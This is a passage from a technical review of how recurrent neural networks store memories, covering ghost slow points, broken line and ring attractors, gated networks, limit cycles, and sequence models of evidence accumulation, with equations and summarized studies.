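In their main two-neuron experiment, noise began before the stimulus arrived, which puts an attractor at a disadvantage. They report that rotation also emerged when they varied the initial noise, and when the stimulus lasted until the decision, which required the network to integrate evidence. In the assessment published with the paper, the journal eLife nevertheless calls the evidence incomplete, partly because the networks are linear and the comparison with other models is limited.

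Recent evidence for artificial networks is thinner. Qin and Sharpee report in *Understanding Memory in Neural Networks through Fisher Information Diffusion*, presented at ICML 2026, that starting weights chosen to preserve Fisher information speed up training and improve memory for sequences. Their method combines eigenvalues near 1 with an alignment between groups of units, so it does not isolate the effect of non-normality. Lee trained only the input and output weights of 32-unit linear networks with fixed recurrent weights. Over 160 runs, the learned input directions reached a median of more than 99.8% of the best possible memory for the task. In Lee's moderately non-normal matrices, with a 10-to-1 range of stretching, the best direction held 4.3 times the average memory, far short of the 32-fold maximum. Lee leaves open whether trained nonlinear networks find such directions.

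Lee's simulations also show that a network can keep information without being able to use it. When the stored pattern kept changing after the input ended, an output trained for one delay fell to chance at other delays, although the state still contained all the information. Transforming the output weights to follow the pattern restored its decisions. A network whose stored pattern changes can therefore fail at delays longer than those it was trained on, even before it forgets, whereas the output of a line attractor can stay the same for as long as the state does.

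During training, the two-neuron networks of Ritter and Chadwick first formed an approximate line attractor, then developed a one-way link between patterns, and only later did their activity begin to rotate. A researcher analyzing the same network could therefore find any of three mechanisms, depending on when training stopped.

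## How can slow points imitate a line of fixed points?

Chains and amplifying networks hold an input while their activity keeps changing. By contrast, activity almost stops changing at a *slow point*, whether or not a true fixed point lies nearby. If a network spends a whole trial near slow points, an observer can easily mistake them for the fixed points of a line attractor.

### The ghost of a fixed point

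The simplest example has one variable:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \mu + x^2.$$

If $\mu$ is negative, there are two fixed points. The one at $-\sqrt{-\mu}$ attracts nearby states and the one at $+\sqrt{-\mu}$ repels them. As $\mu$ rises to zero, the two points move together and merge, and for positive $\mu$ neither exists. This disappearance is a *saddle-node bifurcation*. When $\mu$ is positive, $x$ always increases, but near $x = 0$ its speed is only about $\mu$. This slow region is the *ghost* of the vanished fixed points.

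The time needed to pass through is the integral of $1/(\mu + x^2)$ over all $x$, which is

$$\frac{\pi}{\sqrt{\mu}}.$$

For $\mu = 10^{-4}$ this is about 314 time units. The state spends 294 of them between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, and half of them between $-0.01$ and $0.01$. If it starts at zero, it has moved only to 0.0055 after 50 units. It then escapes at 157 units. (The equation sends $x$ to infinity at that moment, but in a real network other terms take over.)

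A long delay of this kind needs precise tuning. The passage time grows as $1/\sqrt{\mu}$, so a delay ten times longer needs a $\mu$ one hundred times smaller. A leaky integrator needs only ten times more precision for the same increase. If an error makes $\mu$ slightly negative, a state that starts at zero settles at a fixed point.

At the slowest point, the slope of $\mu + x^2$ is zero. In continuous time, the eigenvalue along a line attractor is also zero, so the Jacobian at that point does not distinguish a slow point from a line attractor. The speed is zero only on the line attractor, but a speed of $10^{-4}$ at the slow point is easy to overlook.

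A single ghost can store a graded value only briefly. Over 10 time units, states that start within 0.01 of its centre move by at most 0.0022, so the region behaves like a short piece of a line attractor. By 100 units, a state that started at $x = 0.01$ has escaped, while one that started at $-0.01$ has only reached 0.0022. The position mainly determines the time left before escape. A push from 0 to 0.01 cuts that time from 157 units to 79. To hold a graded value for longer, a network needs a line of slow points.

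### What remains of a broken line

Such a line appears when a small change of weights destroys a line attractor. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, demonstrate this with two units that inhibit each other:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -x_1 + [1 - x_2]_+, \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = -x_2 + [1 - x_1]_+.$$

The brackets $[\cdot]_+$ replace negative values with zero. Every state on the segment from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ is a fixed point, with eigenvalue 0 along the segment and $-2$ across it. The network can therefore store any value of $d = x_1 - x_2$ between $-1$ and 1.

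The table shows three small changes to this network. The first two are examples from Ságodi and colleagues, scaled down a hundredfold. In each case the network starts at $d = 0.5$.

| Change | Drift $dd/dt$ | After 10 units | After 100 units | After 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Self-connections $-0.002$, cross-connections $+0.001$ | $-0.003\,d$ | 0.485 | 0.370 | 0.025 |
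| Self-connections $+0.001$, cross-connections $-0.002$ | $+0.003\,d$ | 0.515 | 0.675 | 1.001 |
| Constant inputs 1.001 and 0.999 instead of 1 and 1 | $+0.002$ | 0.520 | 0.700 | 1.001 |

The first change leaves one stable fixed point in the middle of the segment. The second leaves a stable point at each end and an unstable one between them. The third leaves a steady flow towards one end. After 10 time units, the stored values are still within 4% of the correct value, but after 1,000 they retain almost no information about the starting value except, in the second case, its sign.

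If all four weights change by independent random amounts, the probability that the line of fixed points stays intact is zero. Each end of the segment has an even chance of becoming a stable fixed point. Both ends become stable with probability 1/4, which gives three fixed points. Otherwise there is a single stable fixed point, either at one end or in the interior.

Ring attractors, which store an angle, break in the same way. Ságodi and colleagues randomly changed the weights in a six-neuron model of the fly's heading circuit, and the ring of fixed points collapsed to between 2 and 12 isolated points. The number depended on which weights changed and in what proportion, but it stayed the same when the whole change was made larger or smaller within a certain range.

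In all these examples, the state still falls quickly onto a curve close to the old line or ring, and then moves slowly along it. This curve is called a *slow manifold*. For the first two changes in the table, it is the segment on which $x_1 + x_2 = 0.9995$, very near the original sum of 1.

### When a slow manifold survives

The condition for survival is *normal hyperbolicity*, which for an attracting line means that states return to the line faster than they move along it, by at least some fixed margin everywhere on the line. States on an exact line attractor don't move along it, so the eigenvalue in that direction is 0, and all the others must have real parts below some fixed negative number. The two-unit network satisfies this condition, with eigenvalues of 0 and $-2$.

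Ságodi and colleagues apply a theorem of Neil Fenichel to such lines. Suppose a continuous attractor is bounded, its dynamics are smooth and it is normally hyperbolic. Then any sufficiently small change of the dynamics leaves an attracting manifold of the same shape. Its distance from the original and the speed along it are both at most proportional to the size of the change. Once on this manifold, a state can leave only through its ends, and a ring has none. (The two-unit network has corners where it is not smooth, but its line attracts all states, and Ságodi and colleagues note that the result then still applies.)

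The theorem does not specify how small a change must be, and non-normality can make a small change in a weight move an eigenvalue much further. The strongly amplifying pair from the earlier section became a line attractor when it received a backward connection of 0.05. Raising that connection to 0.051 moves the eigenvalue from 0 to 0.013, which is thirteen times the change in the weight. In a normal network, the same change could move the eigenvalue by at most 0.001.

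Ságodi and colleagues also prove a converse. If a bounded, attracting, normally hyperbolic slow manifold has a maximum speed of $\eta$, then a change to the dynamics no larger than $\eta$ turns it into a continuous attractor. The change cancels the flow on the manifold and fades with distance from it. The maximum speed therefore measures how far the network is from having a continuous attractor. But the change can be any function of the state, so adjusting the network's weights may not be able to produce it.

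The same speed limits the memory error, because a state cannot travel farther than its maximum speed multiplied by the elapsed time:

$$\text{average error after time } t \;\le\; t\,\eta.$$

In the first altered network, $d$ drifts by at most 0.003 per unit of time, so the error after 100 units is at most 0.3. The actual error, averaged over starting values from $-1$ to 1, is 0.13. After 1,000 units the bound is 3, which is uninformative because the whole range of $d$ is only 2.

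Over long times, the arrangement of fixed points determines the memory error. The slow flow on a ring generally has either alternating stable and unstable fixed points or a limit cycle. With four stable points evenly spaced between four unstable ones, every stored angle drifts to one of four values, and the final error averages 22.5 degrees. On a limit cycle, the stored angle keeps rotating, so the error can reach 180 degrees.

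### Slow rings in trained networks

To see which solutions training produces, Ságodi and colleagues trained networks on two tasks: integrating angular velocity for 256 steps, and remembering a target on a circle through a delay. They used ordinary recurrent networks with three different nonlinearities, as well as LSTMs and GRUs (*gated recurrent units*, a simpler gated design). They trained ten networks of each type at each of three sizes, adding noise to the networks' states during training.

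The analysis had four steps:

1. Run the trained network without input for 16 times the length of a trial.
2. Keep the parts of each trajectory where the speed is below a thousandth of its maximum, and fit a closed curve through them.
3. Locate fixed points where the flow along the curve reverses direction.
4. Compute the Jacobian's eigenvalues along the curve and look for a gap between the largest and the second largest.

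Networks that had learned the task well usually had a slow ring with alternating stable and unstable fixed points. Less often, they had a slow torus with limit cycles. None had an exact ring attractor. Ságodi and colleagues show the eigenvalues for two example networks. In both, the largest eigenvalue fluctuated around zero and the second largest was clearly lower.

At 256 steps, the memory error stayed below the bound set by the maximum speed. Some networks that performed equally well at that point differed greatly later. The final error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points, which had not been apparent from performance during the trial.

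These experiments support the theory for networks of this kind, but the setup favoured the result. Noise during training penalizes solutions that do not pull the state back. The output was also linear, and Ságodi and colleagues acknowledge that oscillating solutions may need a nonlinear output. Their broader claim, that good analog memories lie near continuous attractors, assumes a smooth and nearly one-to-one correspondence between activity and the remembered value. They state that effectively feedforward solutions do not meet this condition, so the results are not evidence that a feedforward chain is actually a line attractor.

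### Is it still a line attractor?

These networks arguably have no line or ring attractor, because they have a few isolated fixed points or none, instead of a continuum. A true ring attractor without noise would keep any angle indefinitely, whereas in the trained networks every angle eventually drifts to one of a few values or is lost. Predictions of performance based on the ideal model would therefore be wrong for a trial ten times longer.

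By contrast, Ságodi and colleagues still consider the continuous attractor the right idealization, because behaviour over the relevant period can be arbitrarily close to it. No real circuit keeps an exact line of fixed points, and a strict definition would put networks with four and with six stable points in separate classes even if they worked identically during a trial. The idealization captures the fast return to a curve and slow drift along it that these networks share.

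The two positions agree on the dynamics but differ over what the name should imply. The second seems more useful for explaining a network's behaviour within its horizon, if the researcher has measured the drift and shown that states return to the curve. Its idealization leaves out the fixed points on the curve, which matter for predictions beyond the horizon. It also doesn't justify using the name for a single ghost, which has no line of distinguishable states.

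*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) describes the line attractor of a network trained on context-dependent decisions as a one-dimensional slow manifold. It tests for normal hyperbolicity at the fixed points on the manifold, which is enough when all motion along the manifold starts from one of those points.

*Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) reports trained networks in which the overall level of activity scales down each unit's response. Their slow manifolds consisted mostly of points classed as neutrally stable, with a maximum speed of about $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-4}$. At these speeds, the network's state could drift by up to 0.1 or 0.01, respectively, in 100 time units. Whether this drift is small enough to approximate a continuous attractor depends on how long the delay is and how much accuracy the task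 requires.

### How training creates a ghost

Networks often learn memory tasks abruptly, after a long period of little progress. In *Ghost mechanism*, Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025) trace one form of this abrupt learning to the creation of ghosts.

Dinc and colleagues consider any smooth network $dx/dt = f(x)$ and examine the local minima of its speed. At such a minimum, the gradient of $\frac12\|f\|^2$ vanishes, which gives $J^\top f = 0$. If the speed there is not zero, the velocity $f$ is a left eigenvector of the Jacobian with eigenvalue 0. Every slow point of this kind therefore has a zero eigenvalue, so a fixed-point search that accepts slow points can find a zero eigenvalue even where there is no line of fixed points. Dinc and colleagues call a slow point a "ghost" only if its other eigenvalues all have negative real parts, so that nearby states converge onto a single slow direction.

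Along the direction of flow, the zero eigenvalue removes the linear term. A constant and a quadratic term remain, and rescaling turns them into the equation from the start of this section:

$$\frac{d\kappa}{dt} = r + \kappa^2.$$

Dinc and colleagues then train the single parameter $r$ on a delay task. The output must be 0 until time $T$ and 1 from $T$ to $2T$. The state starts at $\kappa = 0$, halfway through the ghost, so it escapes after $\pi/(2\sqrt{r})$, when the output switches on. The correct value is therefore $r^* = \pi^2/(4T^2)$. The loss is the total time the output is wrong.

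For $T = 100$, $r^*$ is about 0.000247, and the formulas give the following values.

| $r$ | Escape time | Loss | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10\,r^*$ | 32 | 68 | 6,400 |
| $r^*$ | 100 | 0 | 203,000 on either side |
| Just above $r^*/4$ | 200 | 100 | 1.6 million |
| Below $r^*/4$ | over 200 | 100 | 0 |

If training starts at $10\,r^*$ with a learning rate of $10^{-10}$, the loss falls only from 68 to about 64 in the first 750 updates and is still near 49 after 1,400. It then falls almost to zero over the next 140 or so updates. No bifurcation occurs, because $r$ stays positive throughout. The loss drops suddenly because the gradient grows as $r$ shrinks.

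The steep gradient also makes training fragile. The gradient does not fade as $r$ approaches $r^*$, so updates overshoot and $r$ oscillates. If one of them takes $r$ below $r^*/4$, the output never switches on during the trial. Small changes in $r$ then have no effect on the loss, and learning stops. Dinc and colleagues call this region a "no-learning zone". An update from $r^*$ is large enough to reach it when the learning rate is at least

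$$\alpha^* = \frac{3\pi^4}{32\,T^5},$$

or about $9 \times 10^{-10}$ for $T = 100$. Doubling the delay lowers this limit by a factor of 32, or 16 if the loss is an average over time instead of a total.

Trained networks behaved much as the equation predicts. Dinc and colleagues began with networks of 100 neurons whose recurrent weights had rank one, which reduces their dynamics to a single variable. With a suitable learning rate, a ghost formed when the loss dropped, while the number of fixed points stayed at one. With a higher learning rate, a saddle-node bifurcation occurred and the gradient nearly vanished.

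In a further test with 100 such networks, 74 learned the task at some point, but 48 were in the no-learning zone at the end. Making their outputs less sharp restored a usable gradient, and they learned again. This is good evidence for the proposed cause of the failure, because the intervention changed only the output's sensitivity, not the recurrent weights.

Networks with unrestricted weights also formed ghosts on tasks that required remembering a cue or comparing two cues, but these ghosts were combined with ordinary fixed points and curved trajectories. On the delay task, these networks tolerated learning rates nearly a hundred times higher than the rank-one networks did. The evidence for ghosts in these larger networks comes from a few representative examples, so it does not establish how common ghosts are.

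The tasks also limit what we can conclude about integration. The delays were short, between 5 and 15 times the neurons' time constant in the detailed examples. The networks had to time a response or remember one of two cues, and none had to keep a graded sum. The experiments are therefore evidence that trained networks can use ghosts to bridge a delay, but not that they can use them to integrate.

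### Slow directions from gates

The mechanisms so far need careful tuning of either feedback or the speed at a slow point. Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab (2022), in *Theory of Gating in Recurrent Neural Networks*, show how multiplication can relax this requirement. In their model, unit $i$ has a state $h_i$ and an *update gate* $\sigma(z_i)$ between 0 and 1:

$$\frac{dh_i}{dt} = \sigma(z_i)\,(-h_i + R_i) + I_i.$$

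Here $R_i$ is the recurrent input and $I_i$ is the external input. The gate multiplies both the decay and the recurrent input, so when it is nearly closed, both are almost zero and the unit sums its external input.

With fixed recurrent input, the unit's time constant is $1/\sigma(z_i)$. For the gate function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-\alpha z})$, a gain of $\alpha = 1$ and $z = -0.5$ give a time constant of only 2.6. A gain of 15 gives about 1,800 for the same $z$, and about 8,100 for $z = -0.6$. To reach 1,800 without the gate, a unit would need feedback within about 0.06% of 1. With a gain of 15, any $z$ below $-0.5$ is enough, so $z$ does not have to be tuned precisely.

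In a network, other units control the gates, so at any moment some are open and some closed. If the first of two units has a completely closed gate and the second is open with no self-connection, the matrix of rates is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ a & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 0 and $-1$ for every connection strength $a$. In a large random network with infinitely steep gates, each closed gate produces one zero eigenvalue, and the other eigenvalues fill a disc centred on $-1$.

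If the disc's radius is below 1, the network is *marginally stable*, meaning that some small displacements persist and none grows. When a second gate, which scales each unit's output, is fixed at one half, the network is marginally stable for activation gains from 2 to about 6.2. Activity decays to zero below this range and is chaotic above it. The connections are random, with no special symmetry.

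Strict marginal stability exists only for infinitely steep gates. At finite gain, some eigenvalues are slightly positive, although they shrink exponentially as the gain rises. Krishnamurthy and colleagues applied an input for 10 time units along a slow direction in such a network. The network integrated the input and held the result for much longer than the neurons' time constant of 1, while inputs in other directions soon decayed. The state was still unstable, so the memory would eventually be lost.

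The result shows what gates make easy in random, untrained networks, but not how training uses them. It also describes something broader than a line attractor. If half the gates in a network of 1,000 units are closed, about 500 directions hold their inputs, and noise accumulates in all of them. At finite gain the decay rates also spread over a wide range, so the network may lack the clear gap between slow and fast directions that normal hyperbolicity requires. Training can apparently select among these slow directions, since the LSTMs and GRUs that Ságodi and colleagues trained to integrate angular velocity also developed a single slow ring.

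## When do trained networks store a memory in sequences or cycles?

A network can delay a response using either a ghost or a limit cycle whose period is longer than a trial. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025) trained about 80,000 recurrent networks to find out when each mechanism appears.

In most experiments, the networks had 100 neurons with a time constant of 10 milliseconds. Each network learned one of two tasks. In the *delayed activation task*, which Dinc and colleagues used, the output must switch from 0 to 1 after a set delay without any input. In the *delayed cue-discrimination task*, one of two cues appears for 30 milliseconds, and after a delay the network must respond on the matching output channel for 50 milliseconds.

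No signal marks the end of the delay in either task, so the network has to time the delay. A line attractor alone could not solve either task, because a state that stays still produces an output that never changes.

### Slow points or a cycle

In one example, Kurtkaya and colleagues restricted the recurrent weights to rank two, so that two variables describe the dynamics. The network had to wait 75 milliseconds and then respond for 10 milliseconds. What it learned depended on the learning rate, which scales the size of each training update.

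| Learning rate | Mechanism learned | Activity after the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, and the gradient nearly vanished | – |
| 0.01 | Limit cycle | The sequence repeats |
| 0.0001 | Slow points | Activity settles and persists |

Neurons fired in sequence during the trial in both successful networks, so only the activity after the trial distinguished the two mechanisms. The persistent activity at the end of the slow-point solution is easy to mistake for the stored memory, but it begins after the network has finished using that memory.

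The mechanism can change during training. Another rank-two network, with a delay of 150 milliseconds and a learning rate of 0.01, had a line of slow points after 40,000 training epochs. By epoch 67,000 the line had begun to curve, and by epoch 130,000 the network had a limit cycle, even though nothing in the task is periodic.

### Adding a wait after the response

Many experiments end when the animal responds. Kurtkaya and colleagues tested whether ending there matters by requiring the output to return to 0 for 30 milliseconds after the response. Without this extra period, rank-two networks learned slow points for shorter delays and cycles for longer ones. With it, they learned mostly cycles. This difference held up in a comparison of 1,600 networks. When networks with unrestricted weights learned the cue task with an extra period of 50 milliseconds, slow-point solutions disappeared.

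A likely reason is that a state that has passed through a single ghost comes to rest on the far side, where the output is 1. The network then needs a way to return the output to 0, which a cycle provides. The task doesn't strictly require a cycle, though, because a state could pass through the response region once and come to rest where the output is 0.

To classify the larger trained networks, Kurtkaya and colleagues ran each one for nine more trial lengths and measured how much of the variation in its two main activity patterns was slow. They classed a successful network as a limit cycle if less than half of that variation was slow, and as a slow-point network otherwise. This method doesn't require finding a slow point, so a feedforward chain that eventually came to rest could also be classed as a slow-point network.

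### Why long delays favour cycles

Kurtkaya and colleagues explain the effect of the delay with a state that moves around a circle:

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = \rho\,(1-\rho^2), \qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt} = 2\pi r.$$

Here $\rho$ is the distance from the centre, $\theta$ is the angle and $r$ is the number of laps per unit time. The output is 0 for the first half of a lap and 1 for the second half. Half a lap takes $1/(2r)$, so the correct value for a delay $T$ is $r = 1/(2T)$. Like the ghost, the cycle has a no-learning zone, where $r$ is so small that the first half-lap outlasts the trial.

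For each mechanism, one can calculate the learning rate at which a single update from the correct value reaches this zone. If the response time $R$ is much shorter than the delay, and time is in units of the network's time constant, the limits are

$$\alpha_{\text{ghost}} \approx \frac{\pi^4 R}{4\,T^5}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{cycle}} \approx \frac{R}{4\,T^3}.$$

| Delay $T$, with $R = 1$ | Limit for the ghost | Limit for the cycle |
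|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00024 | 0.00025 |
| 20 | 0.0000076 | 0.000031 |
| 40 | 0.00000024 | 0.0000039 |

The ratio of the two limits is $\pi^4/T^2$, so the cycle tolerates larger updates once the delay exceeds $\pi^2$ (about ten) time constants. If the response lasts as long as the delay, the powers of $T$ are 4 and 2 instead of 5 and 3.

These powers depend on which quantity training adjusts. If training adjusted the half-lap's duration directly instead of $r$, the cycle's limit would *rise* in proportion to the delay. The equations therefore can't determine what happens in a network with 10,000 recurrent weights, and the simulations matter more.

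The simulations agreed with the predicted ranges. In unrestricted networks on the cue task, the learning rate above which training failed was inversely proportional to the delay raised to the power 2.72, while the limit for slow-point solutions was inversely proportional to the delay raised to the power 4.05. Doubling the delay therefore lowers the two limits by factors of about 7 and 17. Both mechanisms appeared at low learning rates, only cycles appeared at higher rates, and training failed at the highest rates. When Kurtkaya and colleagues removed the delay and lengthened the response instead, the power was only 0.38, which supports their view that the delay causes the steep decline.

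The evidence that the learning rate itself determines the mechanism is a little weaker, because networks with high learning rates also had more training, measured as the learning rate times the number of epochs. The number of epochs was 30 divided by the learning rate, with a minimum of 1,000, so this product was 30 at a rate of 0.01 but 100 at a rate of 0.1. Further training can turn slow points into a cycle. However, the difference in training does not explain why longer delays favoured cycles at a fixed learning rate.

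### Four mechanisms on one task

Neuroscientists have long contrasted *persistent* memory, in which a nearly constant pattern of activity holds the memory, with *sequential* memory, in which the active neurons change over time. In *A Diverse Range of Factors Affect the Nature of Neural Representations Underlying Short-Term Memory*, Orhan and Ma (2019) trained recurrent networks on several tasks to find the conditions that produce each kind. Both kinds emerged, depending on details of the task and training.

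Ghazizadeh and Ching (2021), in *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, kept the task fixed and varied the networks' initial properties. Their 1,524 successful networks, each with 1,000 units, learned to add two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1. Each digit was presented as a noisy two-dimensional signal lasting ten time constants, followed by a delay of five time constants. To identify the memory mechanism, they stopped the trial at the end of the first delay and let the network run without input for ten trial lengths.

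| Mechanism | Networks | Behaviour without further input |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fixed point | 703 (46%) | Stays at a fixed point that represents the digit |
| Indirect fixed point | 534 (35%) | Drifts to a fixed point that is the same for both digits |
| Limit cycle | 182 (12%) | Approaches a cycle |
| Mixed | 105 (7%) | Approaches a fixed point or a cycle, depending on the stimulus |

The percentages depend on the settings that Ghazizadeh and Ching tried. Strong initial feedback weights tended to produce direct fixed points, while weak ones produced only the indirect and cyclic mechanisms. The results also depended on their training method, which penalized errors only during the delays and the response. When they used the standard method, the indirect mechanism did not appear.

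In the indirect networks, activity changed during the delay while a fixed weighted sum of that activity stayed nearly constant, as in a feedforward chain. The state moved along a slow manifold, and neurons that peaked at similar times were more strongly connected. Ghazizadeh and Ching compare this wiring to a "daisy chain". Some of these networks may therefore combine a slow manifold with a chain.

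The direct networks still held the digit when the delay was five times as long, whereas the indirect networks held it for about twice the original delay and then gradually lost it. But noise added to the first digit quickly disrupted the direct networks, while the indirect and cyclic networks tolerated noise with more than ten times the variance of the stimulus.

Ghazizadeh and Ching traced the failures to noise that accumulated while the digit was present and pushed the state towards the wrong fixed point. An indirect network has no competing fixed point to capture the state. This test measures how well a network encodes a noisy digit, so it doesn't show that the indirect networks protect a stored memory better during the delay.

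The activity a network finally settles into may not be what stored its memory. *Short term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2020) describes activity that slows near slow points during the delay and settles into a limit cycle only much later. Similarly, Ghazizadeh and Ching conclude that slow manifolds store the digit in their networks, and that the cycles help shape these manifolds but don't store the digit themselves.

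### Storing a value in the phase of a cycle

A cycle can also store a memory in its *phase*, the state's position along the orbit. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (Park, Ságodi and Sokół, 2023) argues that this kind of memory is especially suited to learning.

Their argument starts from vanishing gradients. A network with two stable fixed points can store one of two cues forever, but small differences around each point die away, and the gradient used for training vanishes with them. A line attractor avoids this but needs finely tuned parameters.

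On a stable limit cycle, a small shift along the orbit persists, so the phase can hold a graded value. A small change to the weights normally alters the cycle only slightly. The same holds for *quasi-periodic* activity, which combines oscillations whose periods never line up exactly. Park and colleagues conjecture that periodic and quasi-periodic dynamics are the only ones that both preserve the training signal and survive small changes to the weights. They also report that initializing artificial networks according to this theory worked better than standard methods on tasks that require learning temporal dynamics.

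However, a weight error can still make the readout wrong. If the error makes the state rotate 1% too fast, the phase is off by 3.6 degrees after one cycle and 36 degrees after ten. An output can correct for this only if it has a reference with the same error, such as a second oscillation.

Integration is harder than storage because each input must advance the phase by the same amount wherever the state is. An ordinary input does not do this. In the circular model above, a small horizontal push of size $\varepsilon$ changes the phase by $-\varepsilon\sin\theta$, so two equal pushes half a lap apart cancel. To integrate, the network would need connections that rotate the input's direction along with the state. Park and colleagues propose a mechanism for integrating and maintaining head direction without a ring attractor, so they do not regard this kind of memory as limited to single cues.

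### Remembering one cue or adding many

Most of these experiments used tasks that were much less demanding than integration. With two possible cues, the network has to distinguish only two cases, and nothing new arrives during the delay. An integrator that sums 100 inputs of $+1$ or $-1$ has to distinguish 101 possible totals. It must also give every input the same effect, regardless of when the input arrives and what the current total is.

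Some studies fall between these extremes. In *Timing over Tuning*, Drover (2014) proposed a model that holds a graded stimulus while its cells' firing rates vary throughout the delay. According to Drover, its connections need much less precise tuning than those of a line attractor. However, it stores only one stimulus.

*Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* describes a case closer to integration. In networks trained on a decision task, the paths for different stimulus values slowly separated, which suggests that the networks were accumulating evidence. The state then moved rapidly to one of two temporary resting points, one for each choice, which disappeared after the response. The networks used graded evidence to reach a choice, but held the choice at the end.

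### How a sequence can carry a running total

Brown, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Neural circuit models for evidence accumulation through choice-selective sequences*, studied integration in recordings of 14,247 neurons from 26 mice running through a virtual maze. Towers appeared on the left and right, and after a stretch without towers, the mouse earned a reward by turning to the side that had had more. Neurons in four brain regions fired in sequence along the maze, and many fired more before turns to one side than the other.

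To see how briefly active neurons could keep count, imagine one unit for each position in the maze. When the mouse reaches position $k$, unit $k$ takes over the total from the previous unit and adds the new evidence $u_k$:

$$x_k = x_{k-1} + u_k.$$

With evidence of $+1$, $+1$, $-1$ and $+1$, the four units reach 1, 2, 1 and 2 in turn. Each unit is active only once, but the sequence keeps the running total. Inputs of different ages occupy different stages in Goldman's chain, whereas here all the past evidence travels together and new evidence is added along the way, so the whole total disappears at once when the sequence ends.

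Brown and colleagues built two kinds of model on this principle. In their *competing chains* model, each position has one unit for the left and one for the right, and an external signal activates only the pair at the mouse's current position. While both units of the active pair are firing, the left one follows

$$\frac{dr_L}{dt} = -a\,r_L + b\,r_L + c\,r_L^{\text{prev}} - e\,r_R + f\,u_L + p.$$

Here $a$ is the decay rate, $b$ the unit's excitation of itself, $c$ the connection from the previous left unit and $e$ the inhibition from the right unit. The cue $u_L$ has strength $f$, and $p$ is the amount by which the activating signal exceeds the firing threshold. Subtracting the matching equation for the right unit gives the difference $d = r_L - r_R$:

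$$\frac{dd}{dt} = (b + e - a)\,d + c\,d^{\text{prev}} + f\,(u_L - u_R).$$

The pair holds the difference without a leak only if $b + e = a$, so each position has its own short line attractor while it is active, with the usual fine-tuning problem. The handover needs tuning too. After the mouse moves on, the previous pair's activity decays as $\exp(-at)$, so it passes on a fraction $c/a$ of its difference if the mouse stays at the new position long enough. If $c$ is 1% too small, only 74% of the early evidence is left after 30 handovers. The pair also stops adding evidence for the leading side once the other unit's firing reaches zero.

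In the *position-gated bump* model, each position has a row of neurons, one for each level of evidence. The location of a bump of activity in the row represents the total. Additional "shifter" neurons combine each cue with the bump's current location to move the bump one place to the left or right. For 30 positions and 21 levels of evidence, this model needs 630 neurons besides the shifters, compared with 60 for the competing chains.

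The competing-chains model predicts that a neuron's firing rises or falls steadily as evidence for one side grows, whereas the bump model predicts that each neuron fires most within a narrow range of evidence. Brown and colleagues found mostly the first pattern in two neocortical regions, the anterior cingulate and retrosplenial cortex, and mostly the second in the hippocampus. As the mouse approached the delay, the two neocortical regions increasingly represented its choice instead of the graded total of evidence.

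These patterns are consistent with the models, but they don't show which region does the integration. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a region could be reading out a total that another region accumulated. The sequence might even arise from combining an ordinary persistent total with a position signal. Brown and colleagues also designed the models' connections by hand, and they suggest looking for the same mechanisms in trained networks.

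Networks trained on integration itself have so far behaved differently. *A Theory of Noisy Linear Recurrent Neural Network Learning Dynamics* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) adds internal noise to a setup like that of Bordelon and colleagues, in which a linear network learns a leaky sum of random input. Without noise, infinitely many sets of weights produce the same output, including non-normal ones. With noise and small initial weights, training aligned the input, output and recurrent weights with the least noisy direction, so a single pattern held the sum. If the noise was too strong and the weights had to stay small, the best solution was to produce no output.

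This task favours a single decaying pattern, because the target is an exponentially weighted sum over all past inputs, which a finite chain can only approximate. The cue tasks of Kurtkaya and colleagues favour changing activity just as strongly, because the network must time its response. The frequency of cycles among their 80,000 networks is therefore a poor guide to how often a network trained to integrate would use a cycle.

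## Can inputs and outputs alone reveal the mechanism?

Sometimes a researcher can observe only a network's inputs and outputs. A chain and a line attractor produce the same output for a while. For linear networks, control theory can be used to determine exactly how long one must observe two networks to tell them apart, and what remains hidden no matter how long one observes.

### The impulse response

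Write a linear network as

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t),$$

where $A$ contains the recurrent weights, $B$ the input weights and $C$ the output weights. If the network starts at rest, with $x(0) = 0$, then

$$y(t) = CB\,u(t-1) + CAB\,u(t-2) + CA^2B\,u(t-3) + \dots + CA^{t-1}B\,u(0).$$

The terms $CB$, $CAB$, $CA^2B$ and so on are the network's *Markov parameters*. De Schutter (2000) explains in the survey *Minimal state-space realization in linear system theory* that they are also its impulse response, the sequence of outputs that follows a single unit input. The output to any other input is a weighted sum of the same terms, so if a linear network starts at rest, no input can reveal more about it than a pulse does.

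*Construction of Minimal Linear State-Variable Models from Finite Input-Output Data* (Tether, 1970) shows that if two networks share their first $K$ Markov parameters, their outputs are identical for the first $K$ steps under every input.

Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, showed that even the complete impulse response determines only the part of a network that the input can reach and that also affects the output. In the two-unit line attractor from the first section, for example, an input of $(1,-1)$ decays without moving the state along the line of fixed points. If all input enters in this pattern, the network responds exactly like a single leaky unit with $w = 0.5$, whatever the output weights. De Schutter notes that the part of a system that the impulse response misses can even be unstable.

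### How long must two networks agree?

Suppose one network has $n_1$ state variables and another has $n_2$. If their impulse responses agree on the first $n_1 + n_2$ terms, they agree on all later terms.

To prove this, run the two networks side by side on the same input and subtract their outputs. The pair is itself a linear network with $n = n_1 + n_2$ state variables:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} A_1 & 0 \\ 0 & A_2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} B_1 \\ B_2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} C_1 & -C_2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

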